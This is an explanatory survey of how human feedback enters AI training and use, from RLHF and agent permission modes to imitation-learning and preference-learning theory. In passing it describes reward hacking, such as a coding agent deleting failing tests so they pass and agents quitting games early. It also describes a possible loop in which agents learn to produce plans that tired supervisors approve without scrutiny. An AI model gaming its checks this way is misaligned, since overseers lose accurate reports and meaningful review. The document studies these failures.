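# Human-in-the-loop optimisation of AI systems: where human feedback enters and how it is weighted

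## Where human judgement can enter the training and use of an AI system

Human-in-the-loop optimisation is the practice of improving an AI system's behaviour with judgements that people give during its training or use. The judgement may be a rating, a choice between two answers, a correction, a reply to a question, a permission, or just the fact that a user kept the system's output. The phrase "human in the loop" predates these systems, and its meaning depends on who uses it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents harm when automation goes wrong. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning, the human's interactions become training data. A programmer working with a coding agent can play all three roles within a minute, which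 is much of why the subject is confusing.

An agent is a program that acts in steps, and its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next action or word. An agent that repairs software bugs, for example, might open a file, edit a line and run the tests. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Somebody has to define the reward. The obvious rule for a bug-fixing agent is one point whenever the tests pass, but the agent can also make them pass by deleting the failing one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of this failure, known as reward hacking, in which agents quit a game early to avoid losing points. Much of the survey's case for human feedback is based on tasks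 like these, where people know roughly what they want but cannot write it down as a formula.

### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, gives a widely used description of the method. The work started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks.

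The InstructGPT team first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly a person would rate an output. In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to raise the scores. No person judged anything in this stage, which makes the method affordable but is also a weakness, because the reward model keeps scoring outputs even when they are unlike any that a rater saw. A team can repeat the last two stages with fresh comparisons of the newer policy's outputs, though most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from policies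 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The main evaluators were the same contractors whose judgements had been used to train the model, a group of about 40 whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test. A preliminary check with contractors who had supplied no training data gave about the same result. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the training procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

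### Six points of entry for one coding agent

Before training, programmers can also write example repairs for the bug-fixing agent to imitate, and criteria for its fixes (every fix needs a test; no fix may delete one). People can also choose the training data at this stage. In an experiment in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an AI agent searched for candidate datasets and a person decided which of them entered the training pool for a small language model. On average, the person's choices matched or beat those of the strongest automatic curator on all three models tested. But on one model the maths score rose from 38.9 to 65.7 while the science score fell from 27.7 to 19.7, a trade-off that someone else might have rejected. Demonstrations have limits too, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, because a learner struggles to outperform the person it imitates and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour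 they would want from a machine. For example, a programmer in a hurry may fix a bug's symptom and leave its cause in place.

Once the agent can produce repairs, raters can score them or compare two repairs of the same bug, as in RLHF. This feedback suits work that is easier to judge than to do, since a reviewer who would need a day to find the fault may need ten minutes to see which fix is cleaner.

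A person can also watch the agent learn and signal approval or disapproval after each step. This is evaluative feedback in the strict sense. Two early methods interpret this signal differently. TAMER treats it as an estimate of the action's long-run value, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. COACH treats it as a comparison with what the agent would usually have done at that point, so an agent that has just started learning gets strong approval for opening the right file, but little once it always does so.

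An intervention interrupts the agent, whereas approval and disapproval let it carry on. The person intervening decides when a decision is needed. For example, a programmer sees that the agent is about to rewrite a database table, stops it, and perhaps types the correct command herself.

During use, the agent may itself ask for human input. It can ask a question, such as whether old versions of the program should keep working, or request permission to run a command. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes how such requests can be handled. The agent sends a request with the state of the task, the action it proposes, its confidence and any constraints. A separate component identifies who has the authority to answer and forwards the request to that person. The agent resumes when the reply arrives.

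After release, users' reactions can become training feedback, even when users don't intend them to. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simpler method. In its code-completion experiment, pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance. Making another edit counts as rejection, and so does not pressing Tab for ten seconds, even if the programmer was only distracted. Acceptance or rejection serves directly as the reward, without a reward model.

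### Changing the model or changing the next action

Developers usually train the agent on ratings, comparisons and users' reactions, so this feedback changes how it later behaves with everyone. When a person refuses to allow an action, the refusal affects only that action. For example, if a programmer forbids the agent to delete a test on Monday, its weights are the same on Tuesday, and it may propose the same deletion to a colleague.

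A human judgement that steers an agent's present action can also be used to train the model, if the system stores it together with the situation that prompted it. When a programmer corrects an agent's patch, the two versions form a comparison in which the correction is preferred. When a programmer takes over from the agent, the result is a demonstration that starts where the agent was going wrong, a situation that programmers writing examples in advance would rarely think to cover. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites PRELUDE as a working example of learning from corrections. This framework infers a user's unstated preferences from the edits the user makes to text an agent wrote. The design in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) includes both uses from the start. It stores a record of each judgement, which steers the present action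 and can optionally update the model.

A middle course is to change the rules around the model and leave its weights alone. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system might stop asking about them, and that frequent overrides are a reason to add constraints or retrain.

Using approvals as training data assumes that people looked at what they approved. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired supervisor accepts a plan because it reads fluently, training counts the acceptance as success, and the next version of the agent produces plans that are even easier to skim and approve. They do not measure this loop in a deployed system. Careless approvals are easier to document. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission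 to act, but reject 39% of the plans it submits for review. The high approval rate is partly due to most commands being harmless. Even so, an answer to a permission request can provide at most about 0.2 bits of information on average, compared with nearly one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, for a verdict on a plan.

### Who judges, when, in what form and with what weight

The same code patch can pass one judge and fail another. A user wants the program to run today, a hired rater may go by how clear the explanation is, and the engineer who maintains the code cares how it will hold up next year. *The Digital Apprentice* faults RLHF as usually practised for fitting a model to a population's preferences rather than to the working methods of the professional who directs it. Mitchell and colleagues want the person who approves an output to have no stake in its approval, so expertise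 alone does not qualify a programmer with a deadline.

The second choice is when a person steps in. The agent decides this in an agent-gated scheme, and the person decides in a human-gated one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two produce different samples of behaviour. When the system asks for feedback, its designers know how it picked the cases, but when people volunteer feedback, the designers have to guess how the cases are distributed. The agent and the person also tend to raise different issues. In the usage records behind Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). An agent that does not know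 it lacks a fact will not ask for it, so an agent-gated scheme alone would probably miss many of the cases where people interrupted.

The choice of feedback form is largely a trade-off between the rater's effort and how much the learner can extract. Zou and colleagues note that ratings are easy to collect but give little information about what to improve, that corrections are informative but laborious, and that inferences from behaviour require no effort from the user but are ambiguous. How much of the output each judgement covers also matters. If a rater marks line 12 of a forty-line patch instead of calling the whole patch bad, the learner does not have to discover which line was at fault.

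Designers can set the weight of feedback without noticing. If a team pools all its comparisons and counts them equally, a rater who labelled ten times as many pairs has roughly ten times the influence. Designers also need to decide how to weight missing feedback. Metz and colleagues point out that when feedback is optional, silence may mean agreement, and that the rare click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably reflects an extreme opinion, so it should not count the same as an answer to a direct question. Their formal scheme also lets a designer treat a demonstration as perfect or imperfect.

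### Waiting for the person, or carrying on

With a running agent, the timing of judgement has a further consequence. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement in the narrow sense, the agent waits for an answer before it acts. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement it continues unless someone stops it. (RLHF goes by the first name and has neither property: as Kaufmann and colleagues stress, the agent does not wait for raters, and raters need not be present all the time.)

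Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes some modes in which the user approves actions beforehand and others in which the user can review or interrupt the agent's work. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it normally makes no edits until the user approves a plan. Another mode lets the agent edit files and leaves the user to review the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, though the user can still interrupt. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default.

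An agent that waits for approval takes up the supervisor's time at every step, while one that carries on may be corrected too late. *The Digital Apprentice* says that, for the work agents now do, such designs either scale poorly or intervene too late. That seems too sweeping, because the harm from late review depends on the action. An unwanted edit to a file under version control takes seconds to undo, so reviewing it late does little harm, but a deleted production database may be gone for good. The sensible arrangement can therefore differ between two consecutive actions of the same agent.

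Cheng and Cheng also distinguish the reverse case, AI-in-the-loop, where the person decides and the machine advises. They observe that evaluators tend to grade human-in-the-loop systems on the model's accuracy and AI-in-the-loop systems on how well the person decides. A system with an approval step could therefore score well on accuracy even if the work exhausts its supervisor.

### What a proof, a simulation, an experiment and a record can show

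A proof can show what follows if people judge as it assumes, for instance if every rater's choices obey one fixed formula with random error, but it can't show that people do judge this way. A test on simulated humans, which are programs that stand in for raters, supervisors or users, can easily be repeated thousands of times and exposes practical failures that a proof may miss. But the experimenter also programs the simulated humans, so the data contain only the human mistakes that somebody thought to include. Jackson and colleagues say they train on real users because the computer on which a coding agent works is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it.

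Experiments with people include real fatigue, habit and inattention, and they let researchers insert cases where the right answer is known. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic had one permission prompt replaced with a plainly dangerous command, so every approval of it was an error. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They may have been less careful than with their own code, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated.

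Usage records cover real projects with real stakes, but usually contain no planted answers. Users also choose their own settings, so a difference between people who approve each step and people who do not may come from the people rather than the setting. Anthropic reports in its usage study that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, enough by itself to shift the averages. Anthropic's model, Claude, assigned the reasons for each stop and interruption, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking them against the underlying sessions.

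## Theory: how a judgement becomes a training signal

A training algorithm adjusts a policy to raise or lower a number, so learning from people requires a formula that turns each judgement into such a number. Every such formula depends on an assumption about the person, for instance that she would know the right action in any situation, or that she praises an action in proportion to how good it is.

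### Demonstrations, and why copying errors compound

With demonstrations, an expert does the task while the system records each situation $s$ and the action she took. The designer then trains a policy to predict the action from the situation, a method known as behaviour cloning. The number to minimise is the imitation loss, which is how often the policy's action differs from the expert's:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\}\big]$$

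Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's, and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the mix of situations that the expert gets into. That mix is the source of the trouble, because the learner will get into others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier bound on the damage. If $J$ is the total cost of a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, then

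$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make its first mistake and also leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards, since the mistake may put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covered. With an error rate of 1%, the bound allows 4 extra mistakes in a 20-step task and 16 in a 40-step one. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so no proof could give a bound that grows more slowly for every problem.

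Ross and colleagues saw the mechanism in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never included escaping from a position right up against one. The policy that copied it often got stuck there, and more demonstrations did not help.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own situations

Their remedy is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner reaches:

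1. The expert performs the task, and the designer trains a first policy to copy her.
2. That policy runs, and the system records the situations it gets into. The expert may choose a fraction of the actions during early runs, so that a poor policy does not spend all its time stuck.
3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action she would have taken there.
4. The designer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains on the whole set and goes back to step 2. After $N$ rounds, the designer keeps whichever policy did best on held-out data.

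The new bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where the last term is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a coding agent that edits the wrong file, $u$ is small, because a programmer can undo the edit in a step or two. With $u = 2$ and a 1% error rate, the 40-step task now has a bound of 0.8 plus the constant, instead of 16. But if the agent can delete the only copy of a database, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

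The expert's share of control must also fall towards zero over the rounds, and the training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Strongly convex loss functions ensure this, but neural networks don't generally have them. Unlike $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest loss that any one available policy could have achieved on the situations visited during training, which may be harder to get right than those the expert visits.

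The bound also assumes unlimited runs in each round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that such results do not guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues prove a version for finite data, but it needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, or about 6,400 for the 40-step example, ignoring constant factors. In their racing-game experiment with a human expert, however, the learned policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

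DAgger's theory treats the expert's labels as correct, even though she must name the right action in situations she would never have got into herself, while the learner is in control. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes her job as deciding whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. This is easy enough for a programmer reading a log but harder on a moving machine. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give useful corrections.

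### How much of the gap is real

For years the two bounds were the standard argument for interactive correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that part of the gap came from the choice of training loss. They score the policy by the logarithm of the probability it gives each of the expert's actions. Over a demonstration, these logarithms sum to the log-probability of the whole demonstration, so the analysis can bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, that chance falls roughly as $\log|\Pi|/n$, whatever the length of the task. A departure can add at most $T$ to the total loss, so the total loss grows linearly with $T$, not quadratically.

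This holds if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, if her policy is among the candidates, and if the learned policy uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that interactive correction cannot do better in general, even on tasks where mistakes are easy to repair. Their result is less reassuring for human experts, whose actions vary. Two programmers may fix the same bug differently, and so may one programmer on different days. When experts act with some randomness, quadratic growth is again unavoidable in the worst case, although a condition similar to easy recovery can remove it.

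Two later results show how much depends on the setting. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures the expert's effort per labelled situation instead of per demonstration, and proves that correction then beats copying when mistakes are easy to recover from. This measure seems fairer when an expert can label a few doubtful steps without redoing the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the effect of errors in copying can grow exponentially with task length, even if both expert and learner follow simple policies.

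In practice, correction still tends to work better. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports that success rose from 66.7% to 87.8% when the same number of labels was moved to situations the learner had visited. Foster and colleagues also expect such benefits, and argue that theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

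### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

Evaluative feedback asks less of the person, who only has to recognise good behaviour. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's signal for action $a$ in situation $s$. At each step it looks up the signal $h$ received since the last step, calculates the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$, and shifts the function's parameters to reduce it. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval:

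$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, TAMER does not add up the rewards it expects in future, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has thought about the consequences by the time she presses the key. If she presses nothing, the program makes no update, since she may be satisfied or have stopped watching.

People also react late. If the agent acts several times a second, a person who presses a key is reacting to an earlier step, so Knox and Stone spread the credit over recent steps according to how likely each is to have prompted the press. They assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. In one of their tasks, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%,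 and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program combines the features of these steps in the same proportions and makes one update.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines. The person's judgement sped up early learning, but the best automatic methods of the time eventually played much better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after learning nothing in their first hundred games.

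Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the function being fitted would keep changing.

### COACH: approval relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by having online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. Each worker learned beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

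The first step of that third round was identical in all three groups. On average, it earned praise if the dog had been bad before (a score of 9.8) and punishment if the dog had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8). TAMER's assumption that an action has one level of approval is therefore wrong, at least in this task.

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built in response, treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

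$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ now and following the current policy afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following the current policy from the start. Suppose a programmer training an agent values deleting a failing test at 0, patching the symptom at 5 and fixing the cause at 10. A symptom patch has an advantage of about +5 while the agent almost always deletes the test, but about −5 once it almost always fixes the cause. Praise for fixing the cause fades once the agent has adopted that fix, so the programmer can stop giving feedback without undoing her work.

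The dog study only partly supports this. If the workers had been scoring advantage, those who had already seen the roundabout route twice would have scored it about zero, and those who had seen a dog perform well would have scored it lowest. Instead, the workers who had seen the route before scored it lowest, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The data show that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

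The update itself is short. After feedback $f$, COACH changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, restricts $f$ to −1, 0 or 1, so that the person supplies only a direction.

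To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH assigns feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a running record of past actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one signal can reinforce a whole sequence. MacGlashan and colleagues used this on a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds. An action's weight in the trace halved in under half a second for ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for a special reward of +4. That was longer than any of the training sessions, so one press of the +4 button rewarded almost everything the robot had done.

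If the trainer's feedback is the advantage, the basic update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH as a whole can behave sub-optimally whether trainers give the advantage, a reward for each step, or a verdict on whether the action was right. They proved that an episodic variant, E-COACH, converges for all three. This seems more useful than convergence for the advantage alone, since a designer rarely knows which kind of feedback a given trainer has in mind.

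### When the assumed model of the person is false

MacGlashan and colleagues also built a small example in which TAMER's assumption makes a robot visibly misbehave. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used a rapid burst of rewards, which the program summed into one large signal, to teach it to stay for the ball. They then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. The robot correctly stayed still when it was shown both objects, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward.

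Suppose the model predicted an approval of 10 for staying and 4 for going forward. The trainer then gives a reward of 1 to confirm that staying is still right. Because 1 is far below 10, the program lowers its prediction for staying, and once that prediction drops below 4, going forward has the higher predicted approval. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely, so this error can't occur.

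More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, because each further mild reward pulls the prediction down towards 1. Unlike ordinary noise, the error from a false model does not average out as data accumulate.

### Comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison contains no number at all, only an order. Most reward-model training gets a number from it by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the rater's choice depends on the gap between two scores:

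$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit the reward model, the designer picks the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

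averaged over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. If the model predicts a gap of 1 and the rater agrees, the loss is 0.31. If she chooses the other answer, it is 1.31.

Only differences between scores affect this loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the data therefore cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 7 on one prompt and 4 on another does not mean that raters liked the first answer better.

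The model relies on assumptions about people that could be false. It implies that if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. The basic version also assumes that all raters share the same scores. Suppose 100 programmers compare a short explanation of a bug fix with a long one, and 73 choose the short one. Each programmer might find the short one slightly better and waver, or 73 might always want brevity and 27 always want detail. The fitted gap in scores is 1 in both cases, and a policy that maximises the score will give everyone the short explanation. Liu and colleagues see choosing the target as the hard part, since average, subgroup and individual tastes are different things to estimate.

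If the assumptions do hold, the errors in the fitted parameters are approximately normal and shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving them takes four times as many judgements. Liu and colleagues caution, however, that these classical results concern a fixed list of items, whereas a language model keeps producing new answers to new prompts.

### From scores to a policy

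With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model trained only to imitate human-written answers. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

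This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and raters score one of them 1 point higher. With $\beta = 10$, the new policy gives the better answer about 52% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it does so 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ practically always. So $\beta$, which the raters don't set, determines how much their judgement counts relative to the reference model's original behaviour.

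The solution is known but cannot be used directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. The reinforcement-learning stage therefore uses PPO to approximate it.

### DPO: skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the sum. They turn the solution inside out, so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

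$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy itself and no separate reward model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

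In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a team samples pairs of answers from the reference model, has raters choose between them, and trains the policy on those choices as it would train a classifier. The policy generates no answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

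DPO makes the same assumptions about raters as the reward model it replaces, and it also assumes that the policy can represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what happens when it can't, using raters who obey Bradley–Terry perfectly and supply unlimited data. In the example, three answers have true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the first answer's probability without lowering the second's. It starts with all three equally likely, for an average score of 2.

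Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities end up at about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average score falls to 1.97, even though every judgement in the data was sound. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower $\theta$ and bring the average to about 2.02.

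Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO picks the scores closest to the true ones among those its policy can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true scores, DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same result. Otherwise, DPO's result depends on which pairs were collected. Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to make the fit more flexible.

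The two-stage method is not safer in every case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF can outperform DPO when the policy is too limited, and that DPO outperforms RLHF when the policy is adequate but the reward model is too limited. Even a large language model can't represent every possible distribution over answers, so the guarantee that the two methods are equivalent is at best approximate.

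Some methods make weaker assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe a family of methods that works with the probability that one answer beats another and needs no hidden score. They also describe DRPO, whose estimates converge on the right value if either the model of the raters or the model of the reference policy is correct. A team that generated its own answers has the reference policy, so its estimates could still converge on the right value even if its model of the raters is wrong, but a team that reuses somebody else's comparisons may have to estimate both.

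## Theory: how much each judgement should count

After turning people's judgements into numbers, a designer must decide how much to trust those judgements when other evidence disagrees. A programmer may approve a step that makes the tests fail, raters may like answers to which the starting model assigns a low probability, and one rater may contradict another. Probability theory gives a fairly definite weight for judgements when people make mistakes, but not when they want different things. In setting the weights, the designer then has to choose whose preferences to favour.

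### Human feedback against a task reward

Many tasks have a built-in reward, such as points in a game. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes such rewards as flawless, because they define success, but poor in information, because they often arrive only at the end. A trainer's approval is informative at every step, but trainers get bored and make mistakes, so TAMER agents, which learn from approval alone, learned fast and then levelled off.

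Knox and Stone therefore took a finished TAMER model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the trainer's approval, and combined it with an ordinary reinforcement learner in eight ways. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow each action. These four combinations, with $w$ as the weight on human approval, worked best:

- *Reward shaping* adds $w\hat H$ to the task reward.
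- *Q augmentation* adds $w\hat H$ to the estimate $Q$ wherever the learner uses it.
- *Action biasing* adds $w\hat H$ to $Q$ only while the learner is choosing an action, and leaves it out when updating $Q$.
- *Control sharing* lets $\hat H$ choose the action outright with probability $w$.

In the test task, the learner had to get a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth, and it lost one point per time step. Action biasing did best overall, both with a typical trainer's model and with the model from the best of 19 trainers. In all of these methods except Q augmentation, $w$ shrank by 2% after each attempt, so the trainer's influence halved about every 34 attempts and had almost disappeared by the last of the 500. Most of the methods that failed changed the learner's inputs or initial estimates instead.

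Knox and Stone's follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both the learner alone and the trainer's model alone. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the new task, even at the best weight they tried. By their account, steering the agent's choices leaves it free to learn accurate values from experience, whereas extra reward changes the values themselves. In an extreme case from later Pac-Man experiments, an agent that received approval as extra reward shuttled between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

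A weight that only shrinks is no use if the trainer comes back later. In their second paper, Knox and Stone raise $w$ in situations similar to those the trainer has recently judged and let it fade elsewhere. Agents using this scheme outperformed the plain learner in every condition, but each condition had only three runs, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

### Policy shaping: a weight from the trainer's accuracy

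None of these schedules depends on how often the trainer is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, derive the weight from exactly that. A trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability $C$. If an action has $D$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a right action is

$$\frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

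This is Bayes' rule with even starting odds. When $C = 0.8$, a label is four times as likely to be correct as incorrect, so each "right" multiplies the odds by 4 and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Two net approvals give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the trainer is right 55% of the time, the same two approvals give 60%, and it takes 14 to reach 94%. At $C = 0.5$ the labels have no effect.

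The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those it has worked out from the task reward. Suppose its experience gives a 30% chance that the first of two actions is the better one. Two net approvals from the 80% trainer raise that to 87%. If long experience had reduced the chance to 0.1%, the same approvals would raise it only to 1.6%. The trainer's influence therefore fades as the agent gathers its own evidence, and the designer doesn't need to schedule this decline.

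Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the trainer. When every action got a correct label, policy shaping learned faster than action biasing, control sharing or reward shaping. When only 55% of labels were right, the Pac-Man agent did worse with each of the three older methods than if it had ignored the trainer, and about the same with policy shaping. The comparison somewhat favours policy shaping, because it received the true value of $C$ while the older methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. But those settings also stopped working in a larger version of Frogger, where $C$ needed no adjustment.

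In practice nobody knows $C$ exactly. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned little from the labels. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster in both games. Griffith and colleagues nonetheless warn that overestimating $C$ can produce a bad policy, especially if labels are rare. This can happen because, under the formula, a single net approval at $C = 1$ makes the agent certain, and no amount of its own experience can change that.

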